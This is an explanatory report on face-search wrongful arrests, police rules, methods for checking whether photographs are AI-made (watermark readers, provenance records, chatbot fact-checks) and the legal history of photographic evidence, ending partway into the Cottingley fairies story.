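Police credit face search with solving crimes they couldn't otherwise have solved. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years of use, and that police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Error rates in some tests have roughly halved every two years. The 16 known mistakes nationwide look like very few compared with thousands of arrests in one city.

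The comparison is weaker than it seems. An arrest total doesn't show how many of the people were guilty, or how many of them the police would have caught without the technology, and the count of mistakes includes only those that became public. Tests also mostly use better pictures than police have. Katie Kinsey, also of the Policing Project, told the Post that nobody has independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

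More accurate software will produce fewer wrong candidates, but the federation warns that a person checking the software's answers may be unable to correct the remaining mistakes.

The investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is a better argument for face search than any arrest total. Federal investigators used it to help identify people in the crowd, then checked the names using evidence that didn't depend on anyone's face, including phone location data and social media posts. Courts convicted more than 1,200 people. These checks take time, which a department with many minor thefts may not have. The prosecutor in Florence defended his local officers by saying that police must be able to use common sense.

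### Do the rules change what police do?

The rules that governments and police have adopted differ in how much they leave to the officer's judgement.

| Rule | Example | What it demands | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lead only" policy | Jacksonville Beach; Florence | Officers may not treat a match as an identification | Often doesn't define corroboration |
| Ban on relying on a match and a line-up | Detroit, since a 2024 settlement; Indiana | Police need other evidence as well | An officer may count another weak link as evidence |
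| Two-person check | European Union, from December 2027 | Two people must separately confirm a match | Both may be fooled by the same resemblance |
| Ban on police use | San Francisco; Boston; Vermont | Police don't use face search | Also rules out the useful searches |

Jacksonville Beach already had a "lead only" policy when its officer sought the warrant for Dillon. Under the policy, face search results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers were to rely on the agency's own determination of identity. Dillon's lawyers argue that the policy never explained what such a determination involves, so an officer could reasonably think a line-up was enough.

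In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020, and agreed that officers would no longer seek a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Woodruff's case also prompted changes in Detroit. Several states, including Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana, restrict police use of face search in various ways.

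Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on an identification from a face search system unless at least two people with the necessary competence and training have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

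Woodruff's case suggests that having a second person check a match may add little. In Detroit, two people reviewed the analyst's choice, and both agreed with it. The check would be more useful if the second person also saw the other candidates, didn't know which one the analyst had picked, and could answer "none of them", though it would still test only whether the faces look alike.

Evidence that written rules change behaviour is thin. The Post found that most of the 15 departments ignored their own policies, which is evidence against the weakest kind of rule. Departments with a policy may still do better than those without one, as a case in North Dakota suggests. Police in West Fargo and neighbouring Fargo had the same match between a fraud suspect and Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. West Fargo's policy forbade relying on a match alone, and its police declined to seek charges because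 nothing corroborated the match, according to the lawsuit Lipps later filed.

According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city of Fargo admits that its police had no written policy and gave no training of their own. A Fargo detective obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail. The city denies relying on the match alone. Comparing two departments can't show that the policy made the difference, because West Fargo's officers may have been more careful.

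Detroit accounts for three of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's list, and the last of them, Woodruff's, came before the settlement. This could mean that the stricter rule works, or that a later case hasn't surfaced yet, since some have taken a long time to come to light.

Officers can also get around a rule by asking someone it doesn't cover. New York's police may not normally search beyond their own collection of arrest and parole photographs. In 2024 a fire marshal ran a wider search on a protester's picture and sent the results to a detective. A judge later described the fire department as doing "what the NYPD could not".

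Courts may give the "lead only" policies more force. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud after a face search. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling came early in the case. It also concerns a match that allegedly had no supporting evidence, so it doesn't decide whether a line-up counts as corroboration.

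The judge in Osorio's case saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A department could require that explanation in every application. Detectives would state how clear the probe image was, how many candidates the search returned, whether earlier searches had found nothing, and what evidence contradicts the match. They would also include at least one fact that links the person to the crime and is unlikely to be true of a lookalike. The warrant application for Dillon contained no such fact.

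## Newsrooms, platforms and the public: is this photograph real?

Professional fact-checkers treat a detector's result as a lead to follow up, much as officers are supposed to treat a face match under police policies. They need other evidence anyway, because most fakes reach them without any technical mark of origin. *What's the harm?*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. Watermarks gave the strongest evidence of an item's origin, but the researchers saw them in only 36 cases.

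Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of fact checks in that period, up from 8% a year earlier, so verifiers also have to choose what to check. The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 items could cause specific harm, and view counts were a poor guide to which ones. More than half of the items with over a million views had little potential for harm. A fake video of a member of parliament switching parties reached far fewer people but came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

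### How verifiers check a picture

Verifiers look for the earliest copy of a picture, work out where and when it was taken, and ask the source about it. They treat a detector's result as one more clue.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest copy | The picture is older than the event, or somebody altered an existing picture | That a picture with no earlier copy is new or genuine |
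| Place and date | The buildings, signs and weather fit the claim, or they don't | That nobody added or removed something in a real place |
| Contact with the source | Who took the picture and what they did to it | That the source is honest or knows the whole history |
| Watermark reader | One company's software probably made or edited the file | What the software changed, or that an unmarked picture is genuine |
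| Provenance record | How a camera or program recorded the file's history | That the scene wasn't staged, or that the caption is true |

Searching for earlier copies of a picture can settle a claim about it without showing whether AI made it. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* examines a crowd picture that people shared as showing a political march. Others said it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The picture was online before both events.

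Image search results can also mislead. MeNow's *Images IA*, a French guide to Google's tools, warns that the date Google first found a picture isn't necessarily the date it was taken, and that a similar-looking picture is a lead but doesn't identify the scene.

When somebody has altered a real photograph, comparing it with the original shows what changed. In April 2026 Sarah Pochin, a member of parliament for the Reform UK party, posted a photograph of herself with local supporters who appeared to be white. Within hours a version in which the supporters appeared to be Asian was circulating. According to Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026), Google's chatbot Gemini reported a watermark from Google's AI tools in the second version, the leaflets in it carried nonsense text, and a party official confirmed that it was fake. The watermark alone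 would not have shown that the content had been faked, because a harmless retouch with Google's tools could also have left one.

Checking a photograph's place and date means comparing its details with maps, weather records and other people's pictures. Full Fact's *Image of Andy Burnham running has been edited to include film crew* examines a picture that appears to show a crew filming the British prime minister as he jogs near his home. A news agency's photograph from 25 July shows nearly the same scene without the crew. In that photograph a black car is parked facing the police car, while in the fake a reddish car faces away from it. The police car's number plate in the fake doesn't match the plate in other pictures of the run. The fake also has OpenAI's watermark and a microphone coming out of a hedge.

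The source's own account needs checking too. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examined a picture of a Scottish National Party press call with garbled writing on the signs. When Full Fact asked the party whether it had used AI, a spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that somebody had quickly edited the picture to bring out a billboard obscured by sunlight, and that the people in it were "100% real". The party had an obvious interest in that answer. Agency photographs of a very similar scene with legible signs are much better evidence of roughly what the press call looked like.

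Big newsrooms sometimes skip these steps when the story is true. Major British outlets illustrated reports of an earthquake in Afghanistan with two pictures of ruined buildings under a moonlit sky. Google's image search flagged both as made with Google AI, and an expert thought AI had probably generated them entirely. Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* leaves open the possibility that parts of the pictures are real. The earthquake had happened, so nothing about the event would have made an editor doubt the pictures.

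To check the flood photograph, the editor could search for earlier copies and compare the ward's windows and signs with the hospital's own pictures. After reaching the sender, the editor could also ask for the original file and the frames taken just before and after it. A refusal wouldn't prove anything, but a sequence of frames from different angles would be hard to fake before a deadline.

### Five politicians and Google's watermark reader

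Until October 2026, the public generally had to ask Gemini to check a picture for SynthID, Google's watermark. On 7 October Google opened a separate website for this, the SynthID Detector. Kohli (2026) announced it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a way to identify content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao among those partners. Users have to log in and get about ten checks a day, a limit meant to stop people from using the site to learn how to remove the watermark.

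According to the same guide, the detector's design should rule out false positives, because it looks for a deliberate mark rather than analysing a picture for signs of AI. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) published an investigation that casts doubt on this. The detector had reported that five pictures shared by politicians were "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector, and its verdicts on the pictures changed to "Unsure".

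Full Fact calls the pictures "apparently real", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A politician accused of posting an AI picture has a reason to deny it, and may not know if an assistant retouched it. Google's withdrawal of the verdicts is stronger evidence than the denials, because Google would have had little reason to withdraw them if the tool had correctly read a watermark in each picture. But a verdict of "Unsure" doesn't show that the pictures are real.

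Five cases also don't give an error rate, which would require the number of genuine pictures that the tool did not flag. If Google made the tool more cautious about reporting a watermark, the tool will probably miss more pictures that have one.

### How a watermark reader can mislead

According to Infobae's *El iPhone empezó a marcar con una huella invisible de Google* (2026), SynthID alters the picture's pixels and adds no hidden data to the file. Software that reads such a mark generally measures how strongly the pixels show the expected pattern and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold can't be too strict, or the software would miss marks weakened by cropping and compression, so some unmarked photographs may resemble the pattern closely enough to pass. These false matches should be much rarer than with ordinary detectors, because the software is looking for a deliberate mark,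 but they are still possible.

It matters a great deal how rare false positives are. The table assumes that a reader finds a mark in 32% of AI pictures (36 of 112), as in the Full Fact study. The first row uses a false positive rate of 1.5%, roughly the highest compatible with Ali's test of OpenAI's reader, and the second uses an invented rate of 0.1%.

| False positive rate | Flag correct if 1% of pictures are AI-made or edited | Flag correct if 20% are |
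|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 18% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 76% | 99% |

If a picture has a 20% chance of being AI-made and 32% of AI-made pictures have a readable mark, finding no mark lowers that chance only to about 15%. The study also covered video and audio, and it ended before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so the share of AI-made pictures with a readable mark may now be higher.

A picture of a real event can also carry a genuine mark. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google told the charity a mark can't show whether AI made the whole picture or only changed an existing one. This has become a bigger problem since 26 October 2026, when an iPhone update began adding SynthID to pictures edited with some of Apple's AI tools. Infobae describes tests by the technology site MacRumors in which widening a photograph's frame or removing a large object left a mark, but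 small removals didn't.

So the mark depends on the size of an edit, not its importance. Removing a small knife from a hand could leave no mark, while widening a genuine picture of a flooded ward would add one. The update came too late to explain the five politicians' pictures. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could also run it through an AI editor, post the marked copy and invite people to check it. The best rebuttal would be an earlier copy without the mark.

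Marks often disappear as well. Meta uses a watermark called Content Seal. For *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's software, and Meta's watermark detector recognised all of them. When reporters cropped each picture to between a third and a half of its size, the detector missed 55%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. People often crop pictures this much when sharing them, although 40 pictures from one generator give only a rough rate.

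In another case, a fake picture supposedly showing US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread across several platforms as screenshots, and Google's detector still found its SynthID watermark, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. One success doesn't show how often a watermark survives being shared this way. Yet Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture. That claim is too strong, since the European Broadcasting Union's testers defeated the detector by photographing a screen.

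A user who gets the answer "made or edited" therefore still has to find out which it was and what the software changed. The user can ask for the file straight from the camera, a list of the programs used on it, and other people's pictures of the same event. Each of the five politicians could probably have settled the matter this way. This is harder when the photographer is unknown, and the user should then search for the original.

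### Labels that platforms attach

A newsroom can follow up a flagged photograph with a phone call, but a platform's label goes straight to the audience. Alex Marine, a wildlife biologist and photographer, spent two days trying to photograph a rock wren near Utah's Great Salt Lake. Instagram labelled the picture "likely made with AI". When he opened the file for a reporter from Tampa Bay 28, a Florida television station, he found that his only edit had been to crop it.

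Instagram also displayed text disputing the species in two of his other pictures. It identified a bird he had called a king rail as a Virginia rail, and one from Costa Rica he had called a rufous-vented ground-cuckoo as a great curassow. Marine, a biologist, stands by his identifications, though the station doesn't cite an outside expert. Meta didn't answer the station's questions about how its labels work, so it isn't clear whether the wren's label came from a pixel-based detector, data in the file or something else.

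"Likely" is also hard to interpret without a number or a stated error rate. On a large platform, even a system that wrongly labelled only one genuine photograph in a thousand would mislabel 10,000 out of 10 million. Mary Marine said that AI labels could make people doubt the animals and places in real pictures. An experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues gives her worry some support, because labels on AI pictures made people less likely to believe true claims that accompanied them.

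The platform chooses the threshold, but much of the harm from a false positive falls on the photographer. A fairer system would let photographers submit the original file and would remove the label promptly when the file supports them. It would also label retouched photographs differently from wholly generated scenes.

When people on X doubt a genuine picture, contributors to its Community Notes scheme can write a note confirming that the post is accurate, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear under the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts that users had asked X's chatbot to check in January and February 2026. Contributors had written 2,981 confirming notes on those posts, and ordinary readers would have seen none of them.

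### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot instead. Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests on X to the platform's own chatbot, Grok, and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. Renault and colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok's verdict agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves.

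The 58% figure means that Grok's verdicts were about as close to a fact-checker's as another fact-checker's were, on posts where professionals often disagreed. It doesn't mean that Grok was right 58% of the time. Because the professionals disagreed so much, the test can't show how well Grok did on posts that have a clear answer. With 188 posts, the margin of error is also roughly seven points.

The test also wasn't specific to pictures. In Wack and Warren's own sample of 47,899 requests to Grok, about 90% of the answered requests were about whether a stated fact was true, and only 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic. The true share for pictures is probably higher, because the researchers collected requests containing phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct", which would miss someone who asked "is this AI?" Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30% of its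 answers, so most people who asked had no source to check.

Tests of chatbots on pictures have mostly been collections of mistakes.

- AFP (2025) traced a picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir to Google's Gemini. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both called it a genuine photograph of the protest.
- Gavilan, in *This Is Why We Still Can't Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*, summarises a Guardian report on photographs of graves in Minab, Iran. AI tools dismissed them as fake, but experts and investigators on the ground confirmed that they were real.
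- Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in a five-month trial of several chatbots. In one, a chatbot called an AI-made picture of a Ryanair cabin real, and in others chatbots assigned pictures from the conflict between Iran and Israel to the wrong place.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because the journalists were looking for errors. OpenAI fairly objected that Full Fact had used an API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, so the results may not fully apply to ordinary users.

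The Minab error may be part of a pattern. The head of ZeroGPT, a company that sells a detector, told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can make a real picture resemble a synthetic one, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. If he's right, detectors will do worst on some of the photographs that matter most, and people who want to deny an atrocity will be able to cite the result.

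In Full Fact's trial, the chatbots that had got the Ryanair picture wrong gave the right answer after the charity published its fact check. This suggests they found the answer on the web rather than in the picture. A chatbot can help find a published check quickly, but nobody has yet checked the editor's flood photograph.

Searching the web can also lead a chatbot to repeat a false caption. In *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, the charity Full Fact ran stills from misleading videos through Google's image search, which puts an AI-written summary above the results. For at least ten videos, the summary failed to recognise that the material was inauthentic or repeated some other false claim about it. For four of those, it repeated the claim Full Fact had debunked. The summaries changed from one search to the next. Google reproduced some of the errors and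 blamed the visual search results rather than the summaries, but users see the same wrong answer whichever is at fault.

Chatbots have even reported the results of watermark readers inconsistently. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about the altered White House photograph of an arrested woman, which most detectors had judged real in The New York Times's test. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had been involved, then that the picture was authentic, and on a third attempt that Google's AI hadn't made it. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini checks for the watermark and then adds "its own reasoning", so a user can't easily tell which part of an answer comes from the watermark.

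In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that after Gemini had checked a picture with no watermark, it wrongly reported none in a watermarked video checked in the same conversation. The site advised starting a new conversation for each item. The separate detector avoids this fault but is open to the error that affected the five politicians.

### Provenance records

Detectors try to infer a picture's history from the picture itself, whereas a provenance record documents that history from the start. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), as the fact-checking project Annie Lab (2025) explains. A record that follows this standard is often called Content Credentials and is stored inside the file.

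The camera or program calculates a short code from the file's contents, then signs the code and the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public certificate. If somebody changes a pixel without adding a new signed entry, the code no longer matches. Sony now sells a system that signs pictures in the camera as the photographer takes them, according to Gavilan.

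A valid record for the flood photograph would be good evidence that a camera had produced the file. It wouldn't show which hospital the ward was in, or rule out a staged scene or an invented caption. A missing record means little, because a screenshot is a new file that lacks the original's data. MeNow advises readers not to treat a picture as suspicious just because it has no record.

The reliability of a signature also depends on the software that holds the key. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III after a user discovered that the multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued. Honest photographers' signatures lost their value too, because those made before the discovery could no longer be told apart from fraudulent ones. Editors should therefore check both that the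 signature matches and that its certificate is still valid.

### The liar's dividend

People caught on camera can benefit from this uncertainty by claiming that a genuine recording is a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, separates it from a related problem in which nobody lies, but people decide for themselves that real material they dislike must be AI-generated.

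Mohamed studied reactions to real and faked voice recordings from the war in Sudan. In June 2023 somebody leaked a conversation in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and others gave embarrassing views on the 2018 revolution. Ardol replied on X that AI had produced the recording, but investigations found that it was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust, 1.9% believed him and 2.9% were uncertain.

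The most common reason for distrust was disbelief that AI could have made the recording. Commenters pointed out that three people were talking over one another with a satnav in the background, and argued that no program could do that. Others cited Ardol's reputation. Mohamed also studied a recording that really was AI-made, supposedly of Sudan's army chief discussing attacks on civilians, which an Israeli news presenter shared in March 2024. Of the comments on that recording, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust, but only about a tenth of the reasons given for distrust concerned AI. Many more commenters attacked the presenter. People seem to have relied more on what they thought of the speaker and the story than on the sound.

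This evidence suggests that Ardol's lie failed, but the study is a weak test of the liar's dividend. Comments on an unpopular politician's post don't represent everyone who read it, and the most-liked ones represent them even less. The study's distrust category combined doubts about the recording with doubts about the story around it. Measuring the dividend would require knowing what people would have thought if Ardol had stayed silent or admitted the recording was real. The commenters' best argument, that AI couldn't imitate such a messy conversation, depended on what the technology could do in 2023.

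Experiments give better evidence that warnings can spread doubt to true material. Wack and Warren cite a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but also made true information less credible. Warnings can also have the opposite effect, known as the implied truth effect, and make people more likely to believe items without warnings. Both findings come from written news. The closest evidence for pictures is the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which labels had both effects.

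These effects can work in opposite directions, so a platform can't assume that adding labels will make people more sceptical in general. A label on a genuine photograph helps anyone who wants to dismiss it, and a missing label helps anyone sharing a photograph with a false caption.

It is uncertain how much of the public's doubt falls on true material. Wack and Warren examined posts that people had questioned, and Grok labelled 51.4% of them true, excluding those it called neither true nor false. Those labels may be wrong, though Perplexity gave the same answer for 84% of a sample of the "true" ones. People who ask whether a post is true don't necessarily disbelieve it, and some ask in order to mock the poster. Still, if even a third of these posts were accurate, a system that only warns about false ones would leave many genuine doubts unanswered.

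Before publishing a photograph, a newsroom can prepare for a false claim that AI made it. It can keep the original file and the frames around it, record who confirmed the place and time, and describe those checks in the caption or the article. If the subject of the photograph later claims that it is fake, readers can weigh those checks alongside the subject's word and a detector's score.

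## How courts and the public learned when to believe a photograph

In the nineteenth century, American courts began to require something like a record of who had confirmed where and when a photograph was taken, at a time when many educated people thought a photograph needed no one to vouch for it.

### The sun as a witness

Early admirers trusted photographs because light and chemicals made the image, not an artist whose skill or honesty could be questioned. William Henry Fox Talbot, who invented one of the first photographic processes, believed his house was the first building known "to have drawn its own picture". In the 1840s he photographed some china and remarked that if a thief stole it, the picture would be "evidence of a novel kind". He left lawyers to speculate about what a judge and jury would make of it. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010), a history of photographs in British, American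 and Canadian courts, collects many such statements.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Boston doctor and essayist and the father of the Supreme Court justice of the same name, was among the most enthusiastic about photography. He wrote in 1859 that a few negatives from different angles were all anyone wanted of a thing worth seeing, and that people could then burn the thing itself if they liked. Two years later he wrote that a stereograph, a pair of pictures that gives an impression of depth through a viewer, could not perjure itself, because any retouching would stand out. This was a reasonable argument about altering a picture after it was taken, but it didn't rule out arranging the scene beforehand.

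Photographs had earned some of this trust by correcting what people thought they saw. Painters had long shown galloping horses in a "flying gallop", with their legs stretched out in front and behind. *Intention and Artifice*, an essay on photographic truth, recounts how Eadweard Muybridge's sequences of horses in motion showed that this pose doesn't occur.

Photographs were well suited to comparing documents, and lawyers used them for this too. In *Luco v. United States* (1859), the Supreme Court studied photographs of seals and signatures and concluded that a land grant was a forgery. In the Pennsylvania murder case *Udderzook v. Commonwealth* (1874), the state's chief justice wrote that after nearly a generation's experience, courts could accept without proof that photography produced correct likenesses.

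Some writers expected far more of photographs. *The Legal Relations of Photographs*, a January 1869 article in an American law journal, proposed photographing witnesses on the stand and suspects under questioning to preserve "the lineaments of guilt or innocence". According to Carter, the editor of an English journal that reprinted part of it told readers that this wasn't a joke.

In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia considered a photograph of a murdered man whose killer had slashed his throat. Chief Justice James Jackson couldn't imagine a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun. The picture would be more accurate than anyone's memory, he wrote, so "why should not this dumb [mute] witness show it?" Siegel (2011), in *The Similitude of the Wound*, explains that the character of the wound mattered to the case and the body was already buried. A photograph clearly showed the wound better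 than a description could. But Jackson's praise for the sun left out the photographer, who had chosen the angle and the light.

### William Mumler's ghosts

Thirteen years earlier, a New York court had spent seven days hearing how a photographer could deceive people with a camera. William Mumler, formerly a jewellery engraver in Boston, sold portraits in which a faint second figure, which he claimed was a spirit of the dead, appeared near the sitter. Strochlic (2025), in *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*, puts his price at $10 a sitting, more than $300 today, and links the demand to the losses of the Civil War. In Boston, a former client recognised one of the spirits as his wife, who was alive. Mumler moved to New York, where the authorities charged him with fraud after an investigator posed as a customer.

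The case never reached a jury. At a preliminary hearing, a police justice named Dowling had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to send to a grand jury. The fullest account of the photographers' evidence is *Mumler and Henry Newton's Photographic Association*, a letter to a photographic journal by Hull, who despised Mumler.

The photographers showed that ordinary methods could produce the same effect. Oscar Mason copied a small figure onto a piece of mica, a transparent mineral, and stood it on a pin inside the camera, so that its image fell on the plate along with the sitter's. He made ghost pictures in front of at least six people, one of whom understood photography, and Abraham Bogardus did the same for the showman P. T. Barnum. All of them knew there would be a trick and watched everything from the cleaning of the glass to the developing of the negative, but none could see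 how it was done.

The defence witnesses included believers who recognised their dead in the photographs, and others whose testimony was harder to dismiss. According to Papers Past's *A Swindling Spiritualist*, a July 1869 newspaper report, expert photographers who did not believe in spirits swore that they had prepared the plates and adjusted the camera themselves, and that a ghost had appeared anyway.

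Mason's demonstration shows how weak that testimony was. Seeing no trick is strong evidence against fraud only if witnesses usually notice tricks, and at least seven people had just missed Mason's. By the reasoning used earlier for small tests, seven misses out of seven are compatible with a detection rate of up to about 35%. Even at that rate, a watcher would miss the trick 65% of the time, so "I saw nothing" would be only about one and a half times as likely if Mumler was honest as if he was cheating. The true rate could have been higher, because the prosecution had no reason to call anyone who had spotted Mason's method.

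Other evidence came from the pictures. Hull noted that in one, the shadow on the ghost's face was on the opposite side from the shadow on the sitter's. Mumler's side replied that spirits give off their own light, and Hull answered that a glowing body would have no shadow. The sitter in that picture hadn't recognised the ghost as his wife until a believer told him it looked like her. According to the American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*, the prosecution also showed that one "ghost" appeared in pictures from both Boston and New York and was a living person.

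Dowling discharged Mumler. He said he was "morally convinced" that there had been trickery, but that the prosecution had failed to prove its case. Hull blamed this failure on Dowling's refusal to have Mumler's equipment seized, which left prosecutors able to show only that natural methods could make such pictures. Hull also thought Dowling had asked for too much proof, since a hearing of this kind required only probable cause, and a court can convict a murderer without knowing which hand he fired with. There was no trial, although Strochlic and some other modern writers say that Dowling acquitted Mumler.

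Showing that a kind of picture can be faked does not prove that a particular one was. Hull was probably right that the evidence as a whole met the lower standard, since a "ghost" who turned out to be alive tied the deception to Mumler's own work. Evidence of how such pictures could be faked would not have settled the question by itself. Someone who dismisses a genuine recording today because AI could have made it is likewise treating the possibility of fakery as proof.

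Carter shows that people made and shared staged and altered photographs from the start and understood how they worked. The art historian Michael Leja therefore overstated the change when he told Strochlic that Mumler was key to introducing the possibility of fraud into how people thought about photography, and that until then photography "was truth". Exposing a fraud also didn't persuade everyone. In 1875 the French spirit photographer Edouard Buguet confessed in court, demonstrated his methods and got a year in prison, and his followers still refused to believe he was a fraud.

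### A picture with a witness behind it

Some judges and lawyers doubted photographic evidence before the Mumler case. In a dispute over Sylvia Ann Howland's will, which began in 1865, photographers gave contradictory evidence about enlarged signatures. One side's lawyer called the pictures "hearsay of the sun". Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, and courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The lawyer argued that nobody could establish the conditions under which the photographs had been taken. *The Legal Relations of Photographs* replied that a witness repeating hearsay may get the words wrong, whereas a photograph gives the court exactly what the apparatus recorded.

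That reply covers errors in copying but not errors in the original. A New York judge addressed errors in the original in the Taylor will case of 1871, writing that a court would have to ask about the lens, the angle, the sensitivity of the plate, the focus and the photographer's skill. In 1886 a law journal reprinted the article "The Photograph as a False Witness", which explained how framing, lenses and plates that responded only to certain colours could mislead viewers without any retouching.

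By then American courts had settled on a compromise. A lawyer could show the jury a photograph if a witness swore that it fairly showed something the witness knew. The photograph illustrated the witness's testimony, just as a map or a drawing would. John Henry Wigmore, whose 1904 treatise became the standard work on American evidence law, wrote that a picture without a person's word behind it was "mere waste paper". Mnookin notes in *Photographic Evidence* that the witness can be anyone familiar with the subject, not only the photographer.

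The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin wrote the most influential history of the rule that treats photographs like diagrams, *The Image of Truth* (1998). According to Cheng's summary in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026), she explains that judges worried that a picture which seemed to prove itself would take over the jury's job and push aside the testimony on which trials depended. Treating photographs like diagrams avoided this, because courts already had rules for diagrams. Buccafusco's *Gaining/Losing Perspective on the Law, or Keeping Visual Evidence in Perspective* (2004) adds Mnookin's point that judges are used to reasoning by comparison, so it is unsurprising that they used an analogy for a new medium.

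Kenner (1905), in *Photographs as Evidence*, a survey for practising lawyers, illustrates the rule with a case from Huntington, Indiana. A horse frightened by a stump in the street ran over an unprotected drop. The horse died and its owner was injured. The stump had been rolled away and put back before anyone photographed the place, and the city objected that people with a stake in the case had moved things around. The court admitted the photographs because the owner testified that the stump was back in its original position, so on that point they were only as reliable as his testimony.

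In two cases over deaths at railway crossings, lawyers offered photographs taken after the leaves had fallen. Whether the court admitted them depended on whether the change in the scene affected the question the jury had to answer. A Connecticut court admitted the photographs because a witness could explain the difference. An Illinois court rejected photographs that an amateur had taken two months later, because the dispute was about whether parked railway wagons and other objects had hidden the train.

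A California court was just as careful about likenesses, giving little weight to photographs of a child and the alleged father because "strong resemblances between strangers are matters of every day observation". The remark applies equally to a face search that returns one lookalike from 38 million pictures.

The rule didn't control how people reacted to photographs. Siegel writes that by 1900 a photograph was officially only an illustration but often served as independent proof in practice, and that lawyers, juries and many judges understood the difference. If two drivers disagree about a collision and a photograph shows one car on the wrong side of the road, no sensible juror believes the picture only because a witness vouched for it. Cheng thinks the theory had this backwards, since the image usually gave people a reason to believe the witness.

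The rule had practical value even if its theory was wrong. It gave the jury a witness who could be questioned about when the picture was taken and what had changed since. It also meant that a liar had to swear to a false picture and risk prosecution for perjury.

### When nobody saw the event

The compromise of having a witness swear that a picture was fair failed for things no witness had seen. X-rays were the first common example. Nobody could swear that an X-ray plate was a fair picture of a patient's heart, because nobody had seen the heart. Courts admitted the plates anyway, based on testimony from the people who had made them.

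Kenner describes an Illinois passenger who said a collision between electric railway cars had displaced his heart. An X-ray expert testified that he regularly took such pictures for doctors, that he had taken and developed this one, and that it was accurate. The state's supreme court held that this testimony was enough to admit the X-ray as evidence. The railway's expert said the plate had been badly taken and was of little or no value, but the court didn't consider that a reason to exclude it and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

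Security cameras later created the same difficulty for ordinary pictures, since a camera in an empty shop can record a burglary that nobody sees. Courts responded with the silent witness rule, which lets a judge admit a picture without an eyewitness if there is evidence that a reliable process produced it. Usually someone who runs the system explains how it records and stores footage, whether the clock was right and who has handled the file. Cheng cites *State v. Reeves* (2021), in which South Dakota's supreme court set out requirements for video.

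Evidence about a camera system establishes only that the footage is a true record of what was in front of the lens, not who the person in it is. Carter notes a Canadian case, *R. v. Hill* (2005), in which nobody disputed that the security camera pictures were admissible, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because they weren't good enough to identify the man.

### The Cottingley fairies

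A famous case of people confusing a genuine photograph with a true story happened outside the courts. In 1917 two cousins, Elsie Wright and Frances Griffiths, aged 16 and 9, took two photographs by a stream in Cottingley, a village in Yorkshire. One showed Frances with a group of small winged dancers, and the other showed Elsie with a gnome. Edward Gardner, a leading member of a spiritual movement called the Theosophical Society, heard about the photographs and asked experts to examine the negatives.

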